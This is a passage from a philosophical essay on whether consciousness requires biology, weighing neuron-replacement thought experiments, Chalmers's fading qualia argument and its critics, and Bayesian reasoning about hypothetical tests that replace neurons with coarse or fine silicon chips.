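The fourth premise is also empirical, but it is much less certain than the second. An engineer would naturally divide a neuron's work among separate components, such as a dopamine sensor, a memory for the strengths of synapses, and a battery. But a neuron uses ATP for both fuel and signalling, so its signals may change when it runs short of fuel. A chip with a battery would have to calculate how much ATP the neuron it replaced would have had and adjust its signals to match. That seems possible for one molecule, but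 the calculations multiply as the engineer adds others that interact with it.

Nitric oxide is a harder case because it is a gas that passes freely through cell membranes and acts on structures inside, so detecting it only at the synapses would not be enough. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, says a silicon part would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places.

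Cao limits her conclusion to the full set of states and processes that make up a mind in ordinary life. For very specific abilities under restricted conditions, she is agnostic or even optimistic about other materials, since far fewer functions matter. Her argument is therefore compatible with chips preserving the woman's ability to remember seven digits for ten seconds, but it counts against the claim that they could preserve this ability along with everything else her brain does when she is tired, frightened or learning something new.

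### Spikes that clear waste

Seth adopts Cao's argument and adds a case in which signalling helps keep a cell alive. Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels (2023) found that some neurons apparently fire to protect themselves from harmful by-products of metabolism. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Noema, 2026), Seth concludes that a perfect silicon replacement for such a neuron would need a silicon metabolism, and that the replacement thought experiment "fails at its first hurdle". He writes that only another neuron, ideally the same one, could seamlessly replace a neuron.

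The conclusion doesn't follow from the empirical observation about waste. To reproduce these spikes, a chip has to fire when the neuron would have fired. It could do this by keeping a running estimate of the waste the neuron would have produced, without producing any itself. The estimate might be difficult to make, since it would depend on the cell's supply of oxygen and fuel, but it would not be a metabolism.

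Seth's standard of seamless replacement is also too strict. Neurons keep changing, so even yesterday's neuron would not be a seamless replacement for today's. His 2025 claim was more careful and easier to defend. He said that such arguments challenge the assumption that silicon must be able to support mental states, but do not disprove that it could.

Seth also argues from energy use. Software can outlast any machine that runs it, because engineers prevent each machine's physical peculiarities from affecting the program. Drawing on work by Geoffrey Hinton and others, Seth calls this kind of computation "immortal". It uses a lot of energy, because the machine must constantly correct errors to keep its ones and zeros apart. Brains use energy so efficiently that, if they compute at all, their computations are probably "mortal", meaning inseparable from the matter that carries them out. Chirimuuta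 (2026), in *Evidencing Biological Naturalism*, goes further. She accepts that the neuroscience is not settled, but thinks the greater efficiency of processing that depends on its medium already rules out the claim that brain processes are independent of their medium.

Efficiency is good evidence about how evolution built the brain but weaker evidence about what could copy it, because a machine that used a thousand times as much energy might still reproduce what the brain does. Seth himself gives an example in silicon of processing that is tied to its material. Adrian Thompson used a procedure modelled on natural selection to configure chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components lay in relation to the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. An engineer could not have made a working copy from the circuit diagram alone,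 yet nothing in the chips was alive. Kleiner objects more generally in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

### Levels without clean borders

In *On biological and artificial consciousness* (2026), Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru question whether the brain has separate levels to preserve. Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* quotes their two main premises. The first is that brains combine discrete computation with computation on continuous values. Spikes are discrete events, but they and the smoothly varying chemical and electrical conditions around them affect each other. The second premise, "scale inseparability", is that processes at different scales depend on one another so closely that an algorithm cannot be separated from the matter that carries it out. Milinkovic and Aru believe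 brains work this way to save energy.

Both premises are empirical. The first is hard to dispute, while the second may be true to a greater or lesser degree. Seth describes recent measures that could help settle the second. A higher-level description is informationally closed if knowing the lower-level details would not improve predictions of the higher level's behavior. Researchers can use this to measure the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed. Conventional computers are designed to have closed levels, but researchers have to measure how far brains have them.

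Suppose the measurements showed that no level of the brain above its chemistry is even nearly closed. An experimenter could not then change one level alone, as Prinz's test requires, but copying the brain would not be impossible. The blog post *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) points out that technology has layers to help engineers understand and maintain it, a reason that does not apply to evolution. A brain without such layers would be very hard to copy from a high-level plan, but an engineer could still try to copy it from the bottom up, including its interactions.

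Milinkovic and Aru add a philosophical premise, that consciousness depends on this type of computation. Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation* reports that, on their view, a conscious system must perform the right class of computation but need not be literally biological. Aru also co-wrote *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of objections which likewise separates doubts about digital hardware from doubts about computation. Someone can believe that consciousness is computational and still deny that any digital machine could be conscious, if the computation has to be analogue or hybrid.

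### Role and realiser

Godfrey-Smith, Cao, and Milinkovic and Aru argue that the brain's material matters because of what it does. Block thinks it might matter in another way. He distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from the realiser that fills it. For example, a spring and bar can fill the role of a mousetrap.

The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) explains how Block applies the distinction between roles and realisers to the brain in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025). The brain's computations are roles, and "subcomputational" biological processes realise them. Block argues that theories of consciousness have neglected the possibility that consciousness requires these processes. His main candidate for a required process is the way neurons turn electrical signals into chemical ones and back.

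There are therefore two claims that someone who says "biology matters" might be making:

- Only biological material can carry the organisation that consciousness needs.
- The material matters to consciousness whatever organisation it carries.

Suppose a silicon patient matched the woman's organisation at every level of detail. Functionalism holds that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, so a functionalist has to say that this patient is conscious. Someone who believes that only biology can carry the organisation can agree, but will add that no such patient could exist. Someone who believes that the material matters regardless of how it is organised must say that this patient might feel nothing, which contradicts functionalism.

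Pelczar draws the same distinction between Cao, who thinks biology makes a functional contribution that nothing else can make, and Block, who thinks the contribution is not functional. Cao calls herself a "chauvinistic functionalist" and says that her argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle that the same organisation brings the same experience. Godfrey-Smith seems to be on Cao's side of this distinction. According to lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, in March 2026 he rejected the view that two systems could do exactly the same things, internally and externally, but differ in whether they are conscious.

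It is hard for Block to say what a realiser contributes apart from what it does. *Does consciousness require biology?* objects that whatever realises one role also fills others. For example, turning electrical signals into chemical ones is itself a pattern of causes and effects, and a machine with no living parts might do it. If that machine were conscious, its finer organisation would have mattered rather than its material. Block expects that at some lower level we will reach something that isn't computation. This is probably true, but a process can be functional without being computational, as when a stomach digests food.

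Godfrey-Smith raises another doubt about Block's candidate, the alternation between electrical and chemical signals. A purely chemical nervous system would be slow, and a purely electrical one might find it hard to rewire itself through experience. Alternating between the two may therefore be almost inevitable in any complex brain, and Godfrey-Smith does not see how it helps to explain conscious experience.

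The second claim is clearest if it concerns what matter is in itself, apart from what it does. Campero and colleagues describe a version in which consciousness depends on the intrinsic nature of carbon, so even a perfect silicon duplicate of a human would not be conscious. They note that such a duplicate might be impossible, since in air like ours it would breathe out silicon dioxide (sand). They suspect that most defenders of biology would say only that carbon is a better building material, which is a version of the first claim.

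Chirimuuta rejects the choice between role and realiser. She thinks that in living, conscious beings the two are so closely related that consciousness cannot be independent of its medium. Her position, too, is closer to Cao's than to Block's, because for her the material matters through its connection with what the brain does.

### Possible under the laws of nature

Chalmers can reply that his argument requires only that a duplicate be possible under the laws of nature, not that anyone could build one. Many of the obstacles are practical. Block once mentioned mechanisms, such as molecules flowing directly between neurons through gap junctions, that might be "difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space". But no law of nature requires the space to be small, however absurd a large one would be in practice. A radio signal travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Each of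 the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons could therefore be replaced by a transmitter linked to its own computer up to 50 kilometres away, and the signal's round trip would take at most a third of a millisecond. On a single floor, the computers would fill a circle 100 kilometres across, with about 11 in every square metre.

The surgeons could not move all of the neurons' work to computers outside the skull. While living neurons remain, each replacement has to detect nitric oxide and release transmitter where the old cell did. This is hardest in the middle of the operation, because once every neuron has been replaced, the computers can exchange numbers representing the gas. Cao also points out that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes a lot of computation. If the simulation is enough orders of magnitude less efficient than the original, the laws of nature may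 not allow enough time and space to run it.

Nobody has shown that neurons reach such a limit. If they do, Chalmers's principle could still be true, but the gradual replacement thought experiment would no longer support the conclusion that silicon can be conscious. Seth is right that we learn little about our world by "just imagining" what its laws forbid.

### Which functions matter

A duplicate may not need all of a neuron's functions. A neuron maintains its own membrane, for instance, but a chip without a membrane doesn't need to do this. Cao quotes a 2018 review in which Chirimuuta compares the brain's important patterns to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while smaller details change. If the mind depends on patterns of this kind, a chip could preserve them while getting many details wrong. Cao doubts that such patterns can occur in very different materials.

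Experimenters can test which functions matter for memory. They could block nitric oxide in the woman's memory circuits and see whether she forgets more digits. If she remembers just as well under all the conditions they care about, chips that replace those circuits don't need to reproduce nitric oxide's effects. Whether nitric oxide affects her experience depends on where the critical level is. Cao's argument threatens silicon consciousness only if that level is fine enough to include functions that silicon can't perform.

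Even then, the range of possible materials might be narrow but still include more than living tissue. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) agrees with Cao that we probably cannot make silicon neurons that preserve everything relevant to behaviour, but he doubts that consciousness requires a biology very similar to ours. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, and it would be suspiciously lucky if, of all its sophisticated species, only those on Earth were conscious. Some of the others might have bodies that work by hydraulics or light. This is a plausible argument that consciousness doesn't require our exact neurobiology, although it assumes that such creatures exist and are conscious. Schwitzgebel adds that it doesn't show that silicon chips can be conscious, since evolution might always produce some feature that chips lack.

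*Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, argues that because evolved and engineered material can be combined, we are very unlikely to be able to set convincing limits on what could be conscious. For example, surgeons might use a hybrid part that had real receptors and produced real ionic currents but ran on a battery.

### The effect on the test

If some non-living material can match neurons at every level of detail that might matter, surgeons can carry out the replacement Prinz imagined, and the remaining problem is to find out whether the patient still has experiences. If only brain-like hardware can provide the match, they can still run a test, but it will cover fewer biological features. For example, replacing neurons with battery-powered parts that use the same receptors and transmitters would test whether metabolism matters, but not whether the chemistry of signalling does,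 because that chemistry would be unchanged.

If a fine match needs living cells, the deciding experiment cannot be done with chips, because they would change the patient's finer organisation along with the material. If consciousness disappeared, either change could be responsible. If it survived, and we could tell that it had, the result would show that consciousness needs neither living neurons nor whatever organisation the chips had lost.

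In that case, the two claims about biology would also agree about every system that could exist. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* identifies the thesis that biological states are necessary for consciousness, at least under the laws of nature, as crucial to whether machines can be conscious. A follower of Cao could accept this thesis because only biology can carry the organisation, and a follower of Block could accept it because the material itself matters. They would disagree only about a patient who had the full organisation without the biology, and no surgeon could produce such a patient. Experimenters could still make smaller exchanges within living tissue, such as replacing one transmitter and its receptors with another pair that had the same effects. That would test whether a particular molecule matters, but not whether consciousness needs biology, because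 every cell in the patient's brain would still be alive.

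## What the subject's reports can show

Suppose surgeons have replaced the woman's memory circuits with chips. They read her a seven-digit number, wait ten seconds, and hear her repeat it correctly. When they ask what the ten seconds were like, she says that she heard the digits in her head, just as she did before the operation. Whether her report is good evidence that her experience survived depends on what the chips preserve.

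### A dilemma about reports

If the chips preserve every level that affects what she says, she was certain to give this answer. She would have given it if she still heard the digits, and also if the rehearsal now went on without any experience at all. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for changing one's confidence in response to evidence, shows what follows:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if experience survived) / P(report if experience is gone).

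Both probabilities are 1, so the odds do not change. An observer who was 70 per cent confident that the subject's experience had survived should still be 70 per cent confident.

Suppose instead she says that the digits have gone faint, or that she knows the number without hearing anything. This answer is informative, and she may well be right. But the chips must have changed some process that leads to her speech, because otherwise she would have given her usual answer. So the surgeons have changed more than the biology, and they cannot tell from her report whether replacing the biology caused the change she describes.

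Reports are still useful for improving the chips. If the chips keep her memory but lose some of the timing in her circuits, she may complain that the digits used to come in a steady rhythm and now run together. Engineers can use such complaints to work out what the chips are missing. But once the chips are good enough that she stops complaining, her reports no longer help us decide whether she has experiences.

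### Block's harder problem

In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) raises the difficulty for a duplicate that matches us much less closely, the android Commander Data from *Star Trek*. Block supposes that Data is a "merely superficial isomorph" of a human being. This means that Data's mental states have the causes and effects that common sense attributes to ours, and that he resembles us only as far as this requires. Everyone knows that pain makes people moan, so Data moans. But he need not obey the Weber-Fechner law, because it is not part of common sense. Under this law, the smallest difference a person can notice grows with the strength of the stimulus. Someone who can just feel one gram added to fifty, for example, may need two grams added to a hundred.

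Data's behaviour gives us a reason to think he is conscious, but Block argues that other discoveries could cancel it. For example, the case for his consciousness would be weaker if the physical process behind his "pain" were one that, in us, only regulates a gland and involves no experience, even though he would behave exactly as before. Block rules out such discoveries by stipulating that Data's brain is silicon and that the processes behind his mental states share with ours only properties that a toaster also has.

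On these assumptions, Block thinks we have no ground for a rational belief either way. Neither Data's silicon brain nor his behaviour is enough to show whether he has experience. Block adds that we cannot at present conceive of evidence that would settle the matter. The science of consciousness starts from human beings and animals with similar nervous systems. To extend it to creatures like Data, scientists would have to study some that they already knew to be conscious.

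Block argues that even if our experiences help to cause our behaviour, the same behaviour in Data need not have the same cause. He compares two computers that carry out the same computation, one with electricity and the other with fluid in pipes. The fluid helps to cause everything the hydraulic computer does, but it would be a mistake to infer that the electronic one contains fluid. The argument is sound, and it applies to the woman too. Her experience may have helped to produce her reports before the operation, even if something else produces them now.

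John Searle suggested to Block that whether the device is conscious is still an empirical question, because if Searle were the device, he would know whether he was conscious. Block answers that this would not make the question testable in any ordinary sense. The woman is in no better position to convince the surgeons. If her beliefs depend on the processing that the chips preserve, she will be sure that she hears the digits whether or not she does.

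Prinz expects this kind of ignorance to be permanent, whereas Block says only that we do not yet know what would end it. Their duplicates also match us at different levels of detail, and Block leaves open exactly which common-sense facts Data has to match. A patient with very fine-grained chips would share far more with us than Data does, including the Weber-Fechner law and perhaps the brain's rhythms. Block allows that human consciousness might turn out to involve certain oscillations that silicon could also produce. We would then have a better case for the patient's consciousness than for Data's, but we would face the same problem with any duplicate that lacked the oscillations.

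### Chalmers's fading qualia argument

Chalmers accepts that the patient's testimony is predictable. He says of one replacement experiment that there would be no point in performing it, since "we know what the result will be". His argument relies instead on how strange the patient would have to be if experience were disappearing. It concerns qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms, and argues as follows:

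1. Suppose that a silicon system with Chalmers's fine-grained organisation has no experience. Call it Robot.
2. A series of possible systems leads from Chalmers to Robot. Each has one more chip than the last, and all have the same organisation.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either stops suddenly or fades away.
4. It does not stop suddenly. If it did, replacing one neuron could remove a whole field of vivid experience, and the laws of nature would contain a break unlike any we know of.
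5. If it fades, some system in the middle has faint experiences but believes and says that they are vivid. Chalmers calls this system Joe. Joe sees a tepid pink and talks about the bright red uniforms.
6. Joe is rational and attentive, and his mind is working properly. Such beings are not so badly wrong about their own experiences.
7. So experience does not fade, and Robot is conscious after all.

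Chalmers presents this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. He points out that our functioning also changes when experience fades in ordinary life, such as when we fall asleep. Some blind people insist that they can see, but Chalmers attributes their mistake to impaired reasoning, and Joe's reasoning is unimpaired.

In a companion argument about changes in the quality of experience, surgeons install a silicon copy of one visual circuit beside the original, with a switch between them. If the neurons produced an experience of red and the chips produced one of blue, flipping the switch repeatedly would make the colour of an apple "dance" before the patient's eyes. The patient would notice nothing, because the rest of the brain would function as before. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's mistake.

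The argument assumes that the replacement exactly matches the original at the chosen level of description, and it is much weaker if that level is coarse. Suppose surgeons replace Joe's entire visual cortex with a device that looks up the correct outputs in an enormous table. He still says that the uniforms are bright red, and his brain is unchanged if we describe it only as a set of connected regions, but the neural processing that used to go into seeing them is gone.

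Premise 6 is then open to doubt, because a critic can say that the missing processing is the fault in Joe's mind. His experience might have faded along with that processing, as ours fades when we fall asleep, except that the device keeps his reports the same. Premise 4 is also weaker, because replacing a whole region in one step might remove much experience at once without any break in the laws of nature.

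Searle imagined a patient who secretly believes he is going blind while he hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers's reason for dismissing such beliefs also fails if the device matches only the outputs. The device might contain additional processes, and we could not rule out that some of them amounted to a belief with no effect on speech.

The argument is therefore convincing only if the chips preserve the processes involved in perceiving and judging, not just the patient's behaviour. Since real chips would probably lose some of these processes, the argument gives us little reason to conclude that a real patient's experience would survive, and no reason to conclude that it would disappear.

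### Mogensen's reply from vagueness

Other critics grant Chalmers the exact match. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, objects to the choice between consciousness stopping suddenly and fading gradually. He argues that consciousness may have vague boundaries, as baldness does. A man who loses his hairs one by one eventually becomes bald, but at some stages he is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

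Suppose that seeing the basketball game consists in a particular pattern of brain activity across many regions. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, because there is no exact amount of neural tissue that a brain must contain. At the start of the series, the subject definitely has the vivid experience. In the middle, it is indeterminate whether the subject has that experience, though the subject definitely has no other. At the end, the subject definitely has none. The subject never has a faint experience, such as seeing tepid pink, and so never mistakes one for a vivid experience.

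Mogensen compares this to admirers gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some stage, it is indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze statue of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze statue of anyone else.

Chalmers and several other philosophers believe that consciousness cannot be vague in this way. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel lists this lack of vagueness as one of ten features that might be essential to consciousness, and argues that we can't learn which of them are by introspection or by analyzing the concept. Mogensen also has an answer for those who insist on a sharp boundary. If you write a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until the marks no longer form a sentence. Similarly, Joe might keep experiencing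 the uniforms as bright until the activity that carries his experience could no longer carry it. His vivid experience would then stop suddenly, but for an understandable reason.

Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez offered a different defence of sudden loss in 2024. They suppose that the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵,

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons on some scale. If we set the rate of change to zero, the stable vivid state is

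H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L)) / 2.

When L is 0, H settles at 1. When L falls to −0.25, H is still about 0.71. If L falls any further, the number under the square root becomes negative, the vivid state no longer exists, and H falls to 0. Losing one more neuron could therefore end experience completely. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. He also points out that the equation alone does not determine whether H falls quickly, and that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and 0, so there would still be a period of fading, however short.

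The order of the replacements poses a problem for Mogensen's own reply. Suppose surgeons first replace all the neurons that encode visual information. On a simple biological theory, Joe would then have no visual experience but would still hear the crowd, and he would not notice that he was blind. To avoid this, Mogensen adopts holism, the view that each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. On this view, replacing those neurons would make it indeterminate whether Joe had any experience, including of sound. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Mogensen called the need for this assumption the greatest weakness of his reply.

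In the published article, Mogensen adds that Chalmers accepts holism with some reservations. Some opponents reject holism because they think activity in the visual areas can be conscious without involving the rest of the brain. If they are right, people may have experiences they cannot introspect, which casts doubt on premise 6. Mogensen therefore shows that someone who believes consciousness requires a biological brain has a consistent answer to Chalmers, but not that this belief is true. If he is right about the middle of the series, questioning Joe would be even less useful, since there would be no fact about Joe's experience for him to report.

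### Whose introspection can we trust?

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, makes a simpler and stronger objection. Chalmers's argument is meant for people who don't know whether to believe Robot when it says that it sees bright red, since anyone who already believed Robot would not need the argument. But the last system before Robot has only one neuron, and it would be odd to trust that system's reports while doubting Robot's. The same is true of the system before that. Since we trust Chalmers, who has no chips, and doubt Robot, which has only chips, we could extend either the trust or the doubt to the systems in between. Premise 6 assumes that we should extend the trust as far as Joe.

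Schwitzgebel also explains why Joe's mistake would not be surprising. Suppose one part of the brain handles introspection by querying other parts about their states, and surgeons replace the visual areas with chips that send exactly the same signals as before. Even if the chips do not produce an experience of red, the introspecting part will still receive the signal that used to mean red. Similarly, a person with excellent eyesight will call a red tree green if a device between them and the tree turns its red light into green light.

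Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, had already used a similar model against the argument about switching circuits. He acknowledges that real introspection is less tidy than the model, but any process that relies on signals from the replaced part could go wrong in the same way.

According to Mogensen, Block made a related criticism in 2023. Chalmers says that nothing is wrong with Joe's mind because it has the same organisation as before. Block thinks that something is wrong with it, because Joe can no longer learn what his experience is like by introspecting. Denying this on the ground that Joe's organisation is intact assumes that only organisation matters, which is what Chalmers set out to prove.

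These criticisms seem right to me<br>

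## Telling the loss of biology from the loss of a finer computation

Suppose an instrument could detect consciousness directly, so that nobody had to rely on what patients said. Surgeons could then replace the woman's neurons and check whether she was still conscious. But if the chips preserved only the coarser levels, the surgeons might still not learn whether consciousness needs biology, because the operation would have removed both her living cells and any finer computation the chips didn't preserve. Chin presents the caveat about coarse levels as a complication of the difficulty with testing. It is better to treat it as a separate difficulty, because it would remain even if testing were easy.

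The loss of biology is easy to confuse with the loss of a finer computation. In the blog post *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalism into two "flavors". On one, computers cannot match the general abilities of conscious animals. On the other, they could, but would lack some fine-grained process that consciousness requires. His examples of what they might lack are carbon and massive parallelism (a very large number of operations running at once). Carbon is a material, but parallel processing is a way of computing, and silicon circuits can do it. If a machine lacked consciousness only because it worked serially, that would be no evidence that consciousness needs biology.

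Campero and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in criticisms of the "neuron doctrine", the view that spikes are the only brain activity needed to explain cognition and consciousness. A critic might mean that the brain's chemistry matters in itself, that the processing has to be analogue, or only that consciousness needs a different algorithm. A patient whose chips copied only spikes could lose the chemistry, the analogue processing and the required algorithm together.

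### An ideal instrument

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, call a test neutral if it can show people with conflicting theories, to their satisfaction, whether something is conscious. Nobody has a completely neutral test, but we can imagine one that returns either "present" or "absent" and is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the patient is conscious.

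Surgeons have replaced every neuron in the woman's brain with a coarse chip. She can still remember a telephone number, she still does so by silent rehearsal, and each chip fires at the same average rate as the neuron it replaced. The chips have lost the timing of the spikes. There are three hypotheses about what consciousness needs:

- **C:** the coarse levels are enough.
- **F:** consciousness also needs a finer computational level, which silicon could carry.
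- **B:** consciousness needs biology itself, however finely the chips match the neurons.

Chin allows for both C and F, writing that research may show that a coarse psychological level is sufficient, or that a finer neurological level is also necessary. B is close to what Saad calls the biological requirement. We can start by giving each hypothesis a probability of one third. These probabilities and the instrument's error rate are invented for illustration, and the calculation isn't taken from a published study.

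If C is true, the woman is conscious, and the instrument will read "present" with probability 0.95. If F or B is true, she is not conscious, and the instrument will read "present" only by mistake, with probability 0.05. By Bayes's rule, a reading of "present" gives

P(C) = (1/3 × 0.95) / (1/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.05) ≈ 0.905,

and leaves F and B with about 0.048 each. A reading of "absent" gives

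P(C) = (1/3 × 0.05) / (1/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.026,

and raises F and B to about 0.487 each. "Absent" therefore counts heavily against C but does nothing to separate F from B.

An experimenter who believed that the chips had kept all the computation the same would leave F off the list. Starting with C and B at one half each, this experimenter would conclude from a result of "absent" that B was 95 per cent probable. An experimenter who included F would put B at slightly under 49 per cent.

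Changing the starting probabilities doesn't remove the problem. On the podcast Mindscape, Block said that we can extrapolate from ourselves to other beings using either our computational or our "sub-computational" properties, and that he would give each a probability of 50 per cent. If we give B one half and divide the rest equally between C and F, "absent" raises B to 0.655 and F to 0.328, so B is still twice as probable as F, as it was before the operation.

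Repeating the operation with the same type of chip doesn't help either. Susan Schneider, who proposed her own chip test in 2019, accepts that chips and brains will differ at a small enough scale. According to Udell and Schwitzgebel, she holds that one failure might be the engineers' fault, and that only a persistent record of failures would justify blaming silicon. This is a reasonable precaution against faulty wiring, but after ten readings of "absent" from ten equally coarse chips, C would have a probability near zero, while F and B would have about 0.5 each. A record of failures counts against silicon only if it includes chips that match the brain more finely.

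### Trying a finer chip

Suppose the result with the coarse chip was "absent", and the surgeons repeat the experiment with a fine chip that also preserves the timing. F now predicts that the woman is conscious, while B still predicts that she is not. We start from the probabilities after the coarse-chip result, which were 0.026, 0.487 and 0.487.

If the instrument reads "present", F rises to 0.905, and C and B have 0.048 each. If it reads "absent", B rises to about 0.95, F falls to 0.05, and C almost disappears. The surgeons can separate F from B because they found an operation for which the two hypotheses predict different readings.

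This result depends on F being a single hypothesis about a single level. Suppose we divide it into two:

- **F1:** consciousness needs the timing of spikes but nothing finer.
- **F2:** consciousness also needs the steps by which each neuron combines signals in its dendrites.

We give each of them one sixth, so that C, F as a whole, and B still start with one third each. A coarse chip that reads "absent" leaves F1 and F2 with 0.244 each and B with 0.487. The surgeons then try a chip that preserves timing but not the steps in the dendrites, and it too reads "absent". The result is

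| Hypothesis | Probability after both failures |
|---|---:|
| C | 0.002 |
| F1 | 0.017 |
| F2 | 0.327 |
| B | 0.654 |

B has fallen from 0.95 to 0.654 only because we listed another level. F2 and B made the same prediction about both chips, so B is still exactly twice as probable as F2, as it was at the beginning. A chip that also preserved the steps in the dendrites could distinguish between them. If that chip failed as well, B would rise to about 0.97, but dividing F2 to add a still finer level would lower it again.

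There is a general limit here. If B starts with probability b, and all the finer levels that nobody has tested start with a combined probability u, then no number of failures can raise B above

b / (b + u).

Suppose the surgeons have tested every level they can think of, but at the start they set aside a probability of five per cent for levels nobody has thought of. If B started at one third, it can't rise above 0.87. F may not be endlessly divisible, if Block is right that computation stops at some level. But the surgeons would need to know where it stops before they could say that the loss of biology was the only explanation left.

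### Success and failure

We learn different things from the coarse and fine chips. Each row of the table below starts with a probability of one third for each hypothesis, uses a single reading, and again treats F as one hypothesis.

| What the chip preserves | Reading | C | F | B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coarse levels only | Present | 0.905 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Coarse levels only | Absent | 0.026 | 0.487 | 0.487 |
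| Coarse and finer levels | Present | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.026 |
| Coarse and finer levels | Absent | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.905 |

Success with a coarse match is more informative than success with a fine one. If the woman is conscious with coarse chips, she needs neither living neurons nor the finer computation. If she is conscious with fine chips, she doesn't need living neurons, but the finer computation may have been essential. (On the question of biology alone, success with the fine chip counts slightly more, leaving B with 0.026 instead of 0.048. Two hypotheses predict it, so it is less likely to be the instrument's mistake.)

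Failure, unlike success, is more informative when the match is fine. A failure with a coarse match can't be attributed to the loss of biology, because the finer computation has been lost too, but a failure with a fine match can be, to the extent that the match really is fine. So people who think biology doesn't matter should hope for success with the crudest possible chips, while people who think it does should want engineers to build the best chips they can.

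This is consistent with the work of Chandaria and colleagues, whose model gives evidence of fine-grained organisation more weight than surface evidence. They ask how likely a system is to be conscious, given what we know about its organisation. On our starting probabilities, a patient with coarse chips has a one in three chance of being conscious, and a patient with fine chips has a two in three chance. The finer match makes consciousness more likely, so we learn less about which level consciousness needs when we find it in the patient with fine chips.

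### A series of replacements

To separate the hypotheses, the surgeons would need a series of replacements, each preserving everything that the previous one did and something more:

1. the woman's abilities and the methods she uses, such as silent rehearsal
2. the average activity of each group of neurons
3. the timing of spikes within and between groups
4. the steps by which each neuron combines its inputs
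5. the effects of dopamine and other neuromodulators on those steps
6. the physical mechanisms, such as ions crossing a membrane, in parts that are not alive

Researchers could then look for the point in the series at which "absent" changes to "present". If the change came when they added timing, the coarser levels would not be enough and living neurons would not be necessary. To check whether everything they added before timing was also needed, they would still have to build a chip that kept the timing and dropped something else.

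The list includes the last replacement because B can also be divided. Block said on Mindscape that he cares about mechanisms, not substrates. Neurons use particular ions, but he is open to the possibility that different materials could work by similar mechanisms. If every computational match failed and a non-living part with the right mechanisms succeeded, the result would support Block's view and count against the view that consciousness requires living material.

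*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that anyone who thinks the substrate matters must identify the causal role that makes it matter, and that the substrate is not decisive if another medium can fill that role. This is good advice for designing the series, because engineers can only try to reproduce a role that somebody has specified. It is less convincing as an objection to B. If replacements kept failing until surgeons used living cells, we would have evidence that living cells mattered even if nobody could explain why.

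The surgeons should also vary the hardware. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure and is measured by a quantity called Φ. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example from IIT in which three small networks all count to eight, pass through the same cycle of overall states, and give the same output. Because their units are connected differently, one has a high Φ, one has a lower Φ, and one splits into two smaller systems, each with little Φ. So under IIT, matching what a network does is not enough to preserve consciousness if the replacement's parts affect one another differently.

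Suppose the fine chips ran their calculations on ordinary digital processors and the instrument read "absent". A supporter of IIT could attribute the result to the processors' causal structure and predict success with silicon circuits connected more like neurons. That hypothesis concerns causal structure, not biology or computation in the usual sense. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) rightly recommends judging analogue and neuromorphic hardware (circuits that physically imitate neurons) separately, instead of rejecting it along with conventional digital machines.

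Two controls would help rule out simpler explanations. Surgeons could replace some patients' neurons with living neurons that matched them as closely as possible. If the instrument read "absent" for these patients too, the operation itself would probably be the cause. Surgeons could also suppress the activity of a brain region, rather than remove its neurons, while a chip took over, as in Schneider's test. If consciousness disappeared when the chip took over and returned when the neurons resumed their activity, permanent damage from the surgery could not explain the loss.

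Neither control would reveal that the instrument could not detect consciousness in silicon. The calculations assume that its errors are independent, so that an error with the coarse chip does not make an error with the fine chip more likely. Suppose there is a ten per cent chance that it always reads "absent" for silicon, whatever the patient experiences. The probability of B after failures with both chips would then be about 0.79 instead of 0.95. More readings from the same instrument would not fix this, and the surgeons could not calibrate it without a silicon patient whom they already knew to be conscious.

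### Keeping the neurons and disrupting the computation

If nobody can build the fine chips, the surgeons could instead leave the woman's neurons in place and disrupt one computational level while preserving the coarser ones. For example, they might use electrodes to shift her spikes at random by a few milliseconds, without changing how many each neuron fires.

To interpret the result, we need to be more exact about B. Someone who thinks consciousness needs biology may think that the coarse levels and living neurons are enough together, or that consciousness needs the finer computation as well. The hypotheses make these predictions:

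| What consciousness needs | Coarse chip | Fine chip | Living neurons, finer level disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse levels only | Present | Present | Present |
| Coarse levels and finer computation | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Coarse levels and biology | Absent | Absent | Present |
| All three | Absent | Absent | Absent |

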